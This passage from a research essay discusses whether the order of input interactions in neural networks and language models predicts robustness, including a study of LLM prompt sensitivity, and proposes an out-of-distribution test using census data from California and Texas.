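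The middle-order networks complicate the explanation. Normal networks have strong high-order interactions, which should make them more vulnerable than networks trained to rely on middle orders, but normal networks did more than twice as well on the census data. The training losses may matter more than the orders, because their side effects on how well a network fits the data and how it responds to missing inputs could also affect how easily an attack succeeds. The losses also target multi-order interactions, so the results are not direct evidence about AND interactions among a few variables.

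Attacks are also an unusual kind of distribution shift, because the attacker tailors each change to the network. A network can be robust to such changes and still rely on a shortcut that fails on data from another state or hospital.

### Changes to the wording of a prompt

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* studies how a milder change in the input affects 50 open language models. The research comes from Tongji University but is not fully independent of the Shanghai Jiao Tong group, with whom its corresponding author, Wen Shen, has written several papers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS". The input variables were the words of the question and its options, and the template stayed visible as background.

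For each interaction that is salient under at least one of two templates, sensitivity is the difference between its effects under the two templates, divided by the average of their sizes. It is 0 if the effect does not change and 2 if its sign reverses. A model's sensitivity is the average over interactions, questions and pairs of templates, and ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lower score is high, since it corresponds to one effect being about 4.5 times as large as the other.

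Interactions among the fewest words (low-order interactions) were the most stable, and those among the most words were the least stable. Fine-tuned models were less sensitive than base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Models that use all their parameters at once were also less sensitive than those that activate only some. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity too. In each case, most of the reduction was in low-order interactions. Low-order interactions were still the most stable, and high-order ones the least, when the researchers paraphrased or reordered the instructions and when they used open-ended questions.

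Part of the difference between orders may come from the AND formula, which amplifies noise more for larger sets. Changes in the interactions also correspond only weakly to changes in the models' answers. When a model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, as would be expected by chance. When the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions still changed substantially, so their changes must largely have cancelled out.

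Models with higher sensitivity scores gave less consistent answers overall. But computing the score requires running the model on both versions of the prompt, and by then one can compare the answers directly. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake five times. The study shows that low-order interactions are more stable under small changes, but it does not use interactions from familiar data to predict performance on unfamiliar data.

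### A test that could answer the question

A forecast based on interactions would have to beat simpler ones, above all those based on accuracy on held-out data. *Accuracy on the line* (2021), cited in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), reported a strong correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. The correlation has exceptions. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes a debate about it and cites work in which fine-tuning often raised accuracy inside the training distribution but lowered it outside. Interactions would be most useful in cases like these, where held-out accuracy is a poor guide to performance on new distributions.

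The move from California to Texas would be a good first test. The standard version of the income task has ten features, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours. If each feature is one input variable, a person's record has only 1,024 masked versions. Researchers could train 100 small networks on the Californian data, varying their size, starting weights, dropout and length of training. Measuring all the interactions for 200 people in each network would take about 20 million runs, which is manageable for networks this small.

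Before looking at the Texan results, the researchers would rank the networks by a fixed score, such as the share of interaction strength in orders 1 and 2. They would then compare this ranking with the networks' ranking in Texas. They should run the same test on held-out accuracy, held-out loss, the size of the weights and accuracy on randomly masked records. The most informative comparison would be among networks whose held-out accuracies differ by less than, say, half a point. If low-order networks did better in Texas within that group, order would provide information that held-out accuracy does not.

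The reasoning behind the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues suggests a second score. For each interaction, researchers could measure how much the joint distribution of its variables differs between the states, multiply this difference by the interaction's strength, and add up the results. Measuring the difference requires Texan records but not the incomes. A network with a high score relies on combinations whose frequencies have changed. If this score predicted behaviour on out-of-distribution data and the order of the interactions did not, it would matter which variables interact rather than how many.

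One pair of states would not be enough, because some of the many possible scores will fit a single result by luck. The researchers should use some shifts to choose the score and test it on others, including shifts of a different kind, such as from one year to another. They should also include artificial tasks in which the unseen data follow a high-degree rule. The theory of Abbe and colleagues implies that a preference for low order would give the wrong ranking on these tasks. The real data would show how often actual shifts resemble them.

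For language models, Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX makes a similar test possible with less computation. It uses between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masks for an input of n variables, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 words. The prompt-sensitivity researchers could start without running any more masks, because they already have interactions for 50 models under each of five templates. They could check whether a model's interactions under one template predict its accuracy under the other four better than its accuracy under the first template does.
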